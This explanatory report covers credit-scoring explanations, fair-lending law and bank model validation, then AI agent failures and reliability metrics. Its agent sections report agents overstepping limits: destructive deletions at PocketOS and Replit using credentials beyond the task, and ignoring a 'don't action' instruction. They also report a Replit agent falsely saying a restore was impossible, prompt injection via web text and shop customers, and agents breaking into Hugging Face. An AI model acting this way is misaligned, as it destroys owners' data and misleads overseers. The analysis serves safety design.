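A complex model has no table of points, so software has to work out how much each characteristic contributed to the result by feeding the model altered applications. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default at 4% for the reference profile and 19% for a refused applicant. The applicant differs from the reference only in having a credit card near its limit, a short credit history and a new job.

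| Applicant's values put into the reference profile | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Full card | 7% |
| Short history | 6% |
| New job | 8% |
| Full card and short history | 15% |
| All three | 19% |

One method changes a single characteristic at a time. With this method, the new job adds 4 percentage points, the full card 3 and the short history 2. These add up to 9 of the 15 points that separate him from the reference, because the method leaves out the extra risk of having a full card and a short history together.

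The Shapley method, which comes from game theory, divides the whole difference among the characteristics. It adds them in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. The full card adds 3 points if it comes before the short history and 9 if it comes after, so its share is 6. The short history adds 2 or 8, so its share is 5. The new job adds 4 in any order. If the lender reports two reasons, the first method gives the new job and the full card, while the Shapley method gives the full card and the short history, even though the arithmetic is correct in both.

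### Whether the reasons are accurate enough

For a scorecard, they are. The points are the model, so once the lender has chosen a reference, the differences are exact.

A model with three characteristics has only eight combinations to test, but one with thirty has over a billion, so for many kinds of model the software tests a sample and estimates the rest, although shortcuts exist for decision trees. Some combinations also describe people who could not exist, such as someone with six months of credit history who has repaid a five-year loan. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for one means little, yet it still affects the reasons. The software can use only realistic combinations instead, but it may then assign part of the refusal to a characteristic that the model never uses, merely because it tends to accompany one that the model does use. A lender that reported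 that characteristic would be naming a factor it had not scored.

Current attribution methods are not accurate enough for a lender to rely on without checking them against its own model. CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular on complex algorithms, says in a footnote that after-the-fact explanations are approximations, that lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

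A lender can check its notices by taking 1,000 refused applications, setting the reported characteristic in each to its reference value, and measuring how far the score moves. If changing an unreported characteristic often moves the score further, the notices are probably leaving out a principal reason, which the official interpretation forbids. The lender can also count how often two reasonable methods of identifying the top reasons disagree. If they disagree often, a simpler model may be better, though it can be less accurate, as it was in Datta and Prahallad's test.

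Asking a language model why it refused someone credit is a worse option, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the decision.

### Which US rules on AI refusals remain

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they could not give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, released in September 2023 and later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), it said that lenders may not tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

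CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The legal duty has hardly changed, because the circulars mostly quoted rules that are still in force. The statute requires specific reasons, and the regulation has no exception for complicated technology. Under the regulation's notes on the sample forms, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest listed reason if it actually used a different one. The April 2026 changes to Regulation B, described below, did not change the notice rules. But lenders no longer have a clear official statement that failing to understand their own model is no defence, and applicants have less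 assurance that the bureau would act on that principle.

### The two European rulings

European law deals with the giving of reasons through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It permits them in certain cases, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

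In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected credit bureaus' answer to such requests, that they only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA told the applicant the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the bureau claims not to make the decision.

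The second case, decided in February 2025, concerned what the bureau then has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

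The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. The applicant who scored 560 might be told, "If you had been using less than 30% of your card limit, we would have approved you." Anyone with access to the model can test that statement directly, without a reference profile. It is also more useful to her than the words "credit card use" on a US notice. But several such statements can be true at once, so the company still chooses which one she hears.

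### Testing for discrimination

An applicant can learn from an accurate notice why the lender refused her, but not whether the same factor excludes far more people of one race than another, because that pattern is visible only across many applications.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others without a good enough reason. If a lender approves 60% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. In a 1978 guideline, US employment regulators treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and people who test credit models often use the same threshold.

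With 50 applicants in each group, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the lender treated both groups alike. With 1,000 in each, chance is not a plausible explanation. The ratio can be misleadingly close to 1 when nearly everyone gets a loan. Approval rates of 96% and 90% give a ratio of 0.94, although the second group is refused two and a half times as often.

Testers often don't know who belongs to which group either. Outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about race, so testers estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates carry over into the ratio.

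A low ratio doesn't prove that a lender broke the law, because groups can differ in how often they repay, and an accurate model will reflect that. Until July 2026, the test under Regulation B therefore also depended on whether the practice met a legitimate business need, and whether the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less disparate means.

For a model, the last part means searching for an alternative. The lender trains many versions, leaving out some characteristics or adding a penalty for the gap between groups, and compares them at the same overall approval rate. The results might look like this.

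| Model | Area under the curve | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.790 | 0.70 |
| Same model without neighbourhood data | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Short scorecard | 0.740 | 0.86 |

The second model matters most because it ranks borrowers almost as well as the current model, so the lender would struggle to argue that it needs the current model's larger gap. Such alternatives can exist because credit data overlap heavily, and models that use different parts of the data can be about equally accurate while refusing different people. The short scorecard is harder to judge because it narrows the gap further but would approve more people who default.

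If a lender tests 500 versions of a model on the same applications, the one with the smallest gap will have done well partly by luck, so the lender should measure it again on new applications. Because of selective labels, the accuracy figures are also least reliable for the refused applicants whom the new model would accept.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

Regulation B had referred to disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The CFPB removed the reference in a rule issued on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises the change as an affirmative statement that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted companies' lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact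 liability provisions* (2026) reports about 64,500 comments on the rule, most opposing it.

The bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which it reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. Given that reading, it considered it unnecessary to look at the statute's purpose. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, quotes the bureau's view that matching the regulation to the statute is "paramount" and outweighs the interests of those who had relied on the old rule.

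The new text still covers neutral-looking criteria that a lender designs or applies as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or disadvantage people. This fits a manager who picks postcodes to avoid Black customers, but it poorly fits a machine-learning model, which may come to use the same postcodes without anyone at the lender intending it.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the statute's wording supports disparate impact. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established the doctrine. The Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA cited *Griggs*, and Congress later failed to pass two bills, in 1995 and 1997,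 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination.

The plaintiffs also challenge how the bureau made the rule. The bureau allowed 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and the plaintiffs say it offered general economic theory instead of a real analysis of costs and benefits. They add that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, does not lawfully hold the post.

Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis and say they have lost work as lenders adapt to the rule. They have a financial interest in the case, but if they are right about their customers, some lenders had begun to test less before the rule took effect.

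The outcome of the challenge is uncertain. In 2015, the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law's text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, argues that ECOA lacks the language typical of disparate-impact laws and that the Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau. The challengers have a stronger argument from history than from the text, because for decades federal agencies read ECOA as the challengers do. But since 2024 courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to agencies, which weakens arguments that rely on either the old regulation or the new one.

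The rule has not been suspended. The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. An appeal is likely whichever side wins. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second challenge in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

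Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims.

### The laws that still reach unintended discrimination

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home equity and home improvement loans. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims does not depend on that regulation.

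For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the protection now depends largely on state law. NCLC says California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York have strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, and in May 2026 Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. A national lender that uses one model everywhere therefore still has good reason to test it for discriminatory effects.

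Massachusetts has applied such a law to AI. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, and that its refinancing model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. It also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and sent notices with inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to put controls on its models, including fair-lending tests, and to report to the state. No court ruled on the allegations.

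The default rate at an applicant's college is a typical hard case. It isn't an explicit measure of race and may well predict repayment, but using it means judging applicants by what other people at their college did. Removing it, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy is lost would show whether the lender needs it.

### Independent validation in banks

Someone other than the model's developers should check that measurement and the rest of the model. US banks have long had a system for this, called model risk management. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) sets out its current form, in a letter issued jointly by three banking agencies, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, on 17 April 2026.

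Validation begins with conceptual soundness, or whether the design suits its purpose. A reviewer of a credit model would examine why the developers chose each characteristic and whether their data included anyone like the applicants the bank now wants to attract. If nobody can read the model line by line, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing it with other models.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, so the bank expects 100 defaults. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 81 and 119. If 130 borrowers default, something is probably wrong, but the cause could be a recession, which hits many borrowers at once, rather than the model. Breaking the defaults down by score and type of borrower can help identify the cause.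 If defaults have risen at every score, the bank may only need to recalibrate the probabilities, but if they have risen only among people with short credit histories, the model may be handling that characteristic badly.

Since defaults take a year or more to appear, the bank also needs to monitor things that change sooner, such as the mix of applicants and the number of missed first payments. It should decide in advance what results would lead it to adjust or replace the model.

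All this depends on what the guidance calls effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Even a skilled analyst lacks independence if their bonus depends on the number of loans made, and an outside consultant doesn't have the standing to get faults fixed if nobody has to respond to their report.

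Banks that buy a score from a vendor still need to validate it, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data. They can do much of this by testing the score on their own past borrowers. A vendor's performance figures may not hold for a new customer's population, as happened with Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine.

### What SR 26-2 changed

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which had guided banks since 2011.

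| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks it is aimed at | No size threshold in the text | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as its importance and circumstances warrant |
| Effect of not following it | Text silent on the consequences | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Predates them | Excluded |

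The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Large banks cannot safely ignore it, because the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor model management. The statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards is not entirely new, since the agencies adopted rules in 2021 stating that supervisory guidance is not binding. Still, a validation team that wants to delay a profitable model now has less to cite when the head of lending objects.

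The exclusion of generative and agentic AI matters most where a language model reads payslips for a conventional credit model. In that case, the guidance covers only the credit model. A careful validator can still examine the language model's output, because the guidance lists input quality as a source of model risk. For the language model itself, the guidance states only that the bank's general risk management should determine the controls.

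OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request would gather views but would not by itself give banks a new standard. The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

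The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, such as the bank's own losses, reporting errors and poor decisions. A validator can follow all of it without counting the creditworthy people the model refuses. The guidance does not cover online lenders that are not banks. Someone who applies to such a lender for a car loan, in a state without its own disparate-impact law, may see no check other than the adverse action notice.

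## AI agents: how a wrong step becomes real damage

A credit model gives one answer about each applicant, and the lender's rules determine what happens next. An AI agent acts on its own output, looks at the result and acts again. Suppose a customer emails a shop's refund agent about a broken kettle. The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the email and the shop's instructions.
2. It plans a next step, such as finding the order.
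3. It calls a tool, in this case the search function of the order database.
4. It observes the result, which lists two kettles.
5. It plans again with that result added to what it has read, and repeats the loop until it has paid the refund or handed the case to a member of staff.

A model that only answers questions might look at the wrong order and tell a shop's staff that a customer seems to be owed a refund, but the staff would still have a chance to notice the mistake before paying. An agent that makes the same mistake may pay the refund, email the customer and change the stock records, and it will then rely on those false records in later steps.

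Operator, an early agent from OpenAI, ran this loop in a web browser. It looked at screenshots of a page and responded with mouse clicks and typing. OpenAI said Operator could correct its own mistakes and would hand control back to the user when it got stuck.

### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 100 steps of a task right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The table gives the share of tasks completed without error in other cases.

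| Steps in the task | 99% reliable per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |

Real errors are rarely independent, which can make the result better or worse. Suppose the error rate still averages 0.1% per step, but all the errors occur in the 1% of tasks that the agent has misunderstood, where it gets one step in ten wrong. The agent then completes about 99% of 100-step tasks without error, compared with about 90% if errors were independent, but each failed task contains about ten errors. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, an engineer at the cloud provider Railway, describes this pattern without giving figures. He writes that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going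 and sometimes makes things worse.

If the error rate averages 0.1% over all 100 steps, dependence between errors can't push the success rate below 90%, because the chance of at least one error is at most 100 × 0.1%, or 10%. The greater danger is that the average comes from short tasks and doesn't hold for long ones. If the error rate doubles to 0.2% after the first 50 steps, the success rate falls to 86%.

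An agent can get worse during a long task because it loses track of its instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how this happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her much bigger real inbox, the agent started deleting emails. It had apparently lost her instruction when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

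An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better than the table suggests. If it repairs 90% of them before they matter, the effective error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 steps to 1 in 10,000, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 90% to 99%. However, it can't repair everything. If a fifth of its errors are irreversible, and it repairs 90% of the others, the rate of unrepaired errors per step is

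0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.00028

and the success rate is 97%. Irreversible errors were 20% of the original errors but are 71% of those that remain. The agent fails less often, but its failures are more likely to be permanent. A repair is also another step that can go wrong, and one attempted repair caused the best-documented agent accident of 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the company's founder, gave this account the next day:

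1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
2. Without asking anyone, it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
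4. It sent Railway a single delete command, and Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. Deleting them took nine seconds.
5. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.
6. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

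More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It recovered the data on Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway apparently recovered all of it.

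Crane wrote that he had waited 30 hours for an answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in their data, so Euronews (2026) and others were not quite accurate in describing a 30-hour outage.

### Four faults in one accident

The model wrongly deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, based on a guess. When Crane asked why, it replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation, which may not be accurate. The delete command is stronger evidence, and neither Crane nor Railway disputes that the agent sent it.

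Written rules had not prevented it. The agent's reply quoted a rule prohibiting destructive "git commands", which change the stored history of a program's code, unless the user requested them. Taken literally, that rule doesn't cover cloud storage. A person would probably have understood its purpose, but anyone who relies on written rules has to hope that the model will follow their purpose too.

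The second fault was that a token for managing domains could also delete the company's data. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted to limit what it could do. If this token had to manage the live service's domains, restricting it to the live service might still have left it able to delete the live database.

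Critics told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news site. The distinction doesn't matter for assurance, because an agent's permissions include every credential it can read, whether or not anyone meant it to use them.

The third fault was in the cloud interface. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API (the interface for software) took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands as given. Immediate deletion was reasonable when an engineer had written each script and knew what it would do, but an agent acts on its own interpretation of a task. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

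Finally, the backups were in the same volume as the data. Railway had warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", but Crane didn't know this. One command therefore deleted both the database and the main protection against losing it, much as one faulty sensor can disable both a boiler's controller and its safety system.

The two accounts differ most about the backups. Crane believed that everything from the past three months was gone. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on screen. He doesn't explain why Crane waited more than 30 hours without hearing this. PocketOS got its data back through a safeguard it didn't know it had and so could not have cited in a safety case.

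Correcting any one of the four faults would probably have prevented the accident or made it minor, but some corrections are easier to verify than others. To show that a model makes an unrequested deletion in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks without one, and start again whenever the model changed. An engineer can check in an afternoon that the API delays every deletion by 48 hours, and the delay works whatever the agent does. Crane similarly concluded that a model's instructions cannot be the only layer of safety. Delays don't suit every action, though, since nobody can recall an email after the recipient has read it.

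### Causes that recur in other incidents

Excess permission also explains an accident involving a coding agent sold by the company Replit. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze had not removed the agent's ability to change that database. Replit responded by automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

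The Replit agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that he couldn't restore the earlier version of the database. He tried anyway and succeeded, but if he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. The owner of an agent therefore needs a way to find out what happened that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

Ambiguous goals cause trouble when an agent can act on the wrong interpretation. Fowler, a technology columnist, told OpenAI's Operator to look for the lowest price on a dozen eggs with home delivery. He meant it as research, but Operator had the logins for his grocery delivery services and bought the eggs. The Washington Post quotes OpenAI as saying that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that it was investigating why the agent sometimes failed to ask for confirmation.

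Being asked to confirm the purchase might not have helped Matt Smith, an investor who received 72 eggs in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that Smith's agent added four cartons of 18 to his online shopping cart, although eggs weren't on his list, and that Smith then checked out himself. A refund for such a purchase may be hard to get. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, the chief executive of an identity-checking company says that banks treat whatever an authorised agent buys as the customer's responsibility.

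Whether anyone can reverse an action often matters more than how foolish it was. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. The mistake resembled the one at PocketOS, but PocketOS recovered its data in two days, while the TV show reportedly could not air.

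Other people can also cause the damage, because an agent may follow instructions in the material it reads. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal, who were customers of a shop run by an agent, talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Willison (2025) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that text written by strangers could redirect Operator while it browsed.

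Hostile instructions also make estimates of compounding errors unreliable. An agent that fails on one in 1,000 ordinary inputs may fail every time on an input that an attacker has designed, and the attacker can reuse that input.

AI agents can also cause serious harm without an outside attacker. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Scientific American.

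### What incident reports leave out

These cases show how agents cause damage, but not how often. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which covers the PocketOS deletion, draws on three press articles. Like other such reports, it does not record how much agents were used, which is needed to calculate a rate. The number of incidents is also unreliable, because the database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported. Ten similar deletions could therefore appear as a single incident.

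Publicity affects which cases get recorded. Leib reports that Crane's post had over 6.8 million views, but a founder who restores a lost database from a backup within an hour and tells nobody will not appear in any collection of press reports. Including such cases would raise the count of accidents but lower their average severity.

The records can also overstate the harm, because they are often written before the outcome is known. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls the loss at Replit permanent. The owners got both databases back, so a total based on these two entries would overstate the losses.

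In controlled tests, researchers count every run, so they can calculate a failure rate. SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. That rate applies to the tasks the researchers chose, and an agent can exceed its authority without doing damage. If an agent like Yue's could only read her inbox, it would have done no damage by ignoring her instruction.

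## AI agents: measuring reliability and limiting what they may do

A success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Two refund agents might each handle 80% of requests correctly. One fails only when an order was shipped in two parcels, so the shop can send those cases to its staff. The other has an 80% chance of getting any given request right, and nobody can tell in advance which ones it will get wrong.

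Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose measures that reveal it. They draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency** is getting the same result when repeating a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness** is keeping up performance when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
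- **Predictability** is stating a confidence that matches how often the agent succeeds, and that is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- **Safety** is breaking few rules, and none with serious consequences.

### How the scores work

For consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times and work out p, the share of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

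A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. At p = 0.8 the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. The agent that fails only on split orders scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0.36, although both are right 80% of the time.

Testing an erratic agent with only a few runs can make it look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so it would score 0.2 on average. An earlier version of the formula scored agents too low. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave every task with mixed results a score of 0 until four readers independently pointed out the mistake.

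The safety score follows the usual definition of risk:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

A violation has a severity of 0.25 if it is minor, 0.5 if it is moderate and 1 if it is serious. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, although deleting a customer database is far more than four times as bad as a minor violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't offset poor safety. An agent's owner should also count serious violations separately.

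The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, so an agent with a score of 0.85 does not necessarily work 85% of the time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways that are easy to confuse. The measure pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.9, then

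pass@5 = 1 − 0.1⁵ = 0.99999

pass^5 = 0.9⁵ = 0.59

The higher figure is relevant when something can discard failed attempts before they take effect, as when automated tests reject faulty code. It is misleading for a refund agent, whose failed attempts have already paid out money.

Estimating pass^k takes many runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials of one task. Raising 0.8 to the eighth power gives a 17% chance of eight successes in a row. *AgentWorld* (2026) instead calculates the share of all possible sets of eight trials that contain no failure, which is 2.2% for the same results. Ten trials are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

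### What the experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and 26 airline customer service tasks from tau-bench, which involve changing bookings and issuing refunds. Tau-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

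Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%, and changed the formats of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used a language model to look for rules the agents had broken.

Consistency was low in all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and the amount of computing power they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

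Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the request. In a shop, differently worded requests are more common than broken tools.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on tau-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

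Overall, reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. The Princeton tracker gives these scores for the least and most accurate of the 15 agents.

| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.90 |
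| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Random guessing would give a discrimination score of 0.5, so the most accurate agent's confidence was nearly useless for deciding which of its results a person should check.

Even the modest overall gain may overstate the progress, because greater accuracy can raise an agent's calibration score without the agent getting any better at judging itself. For example, an agent that always claims 90% confidence would raise its calibration score from 0.27 to 0.90 if its accuracy rose from 17% to 80%. Predictability, which greater accuracy can raise in this way, accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the two agents in the table.

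### Limits of the study and the main objection

The study covers two benchmarks, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. Another scaffold might give different results. The language model that judged violations can also make mistakes. The researchers ran the models at their least random setting where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

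The 26 tau-bench tasks are also few. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of such tasks could easily score from 65% to 95% on a random sample of 26.

Until agents are perfectly accurate, two with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. One objection to measuring reliability is that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway, because an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

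The reply is convincing at today's accuracy but weakens as agents improve. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency as low as 0.36, but at 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96. Greater accuracy does not limit the severity of the remaining failures in the same way. An agent that fails in 1% of tasks might send a clumsy email each time or delete a database each time.

### Results for newer agents

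Later studies have found the same pattern with newer models. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and ran each one 20 times. A run passed only if the agent left the company's records in exactly the right state and, for some tasks, gave the customer the right information.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
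|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |

GPT-5.4 had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but it had mixed results on 334 tasks, compared with 129 for Astra. A company that could restrict an agent to tasks it had already passed many times might therefore prefer Astra. The customers were played by a language model instructed to stay patient and never change its goal, so real customers would probably be harder to serve.

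The agents' failures were also hard to see. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that 81% ended normally after the agent had called a tool that changes records. A shop that counted every finished conversation as a success would have missed these failures. Comparing the database with its correct final state revealed them. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent had left an unwanted extra change.

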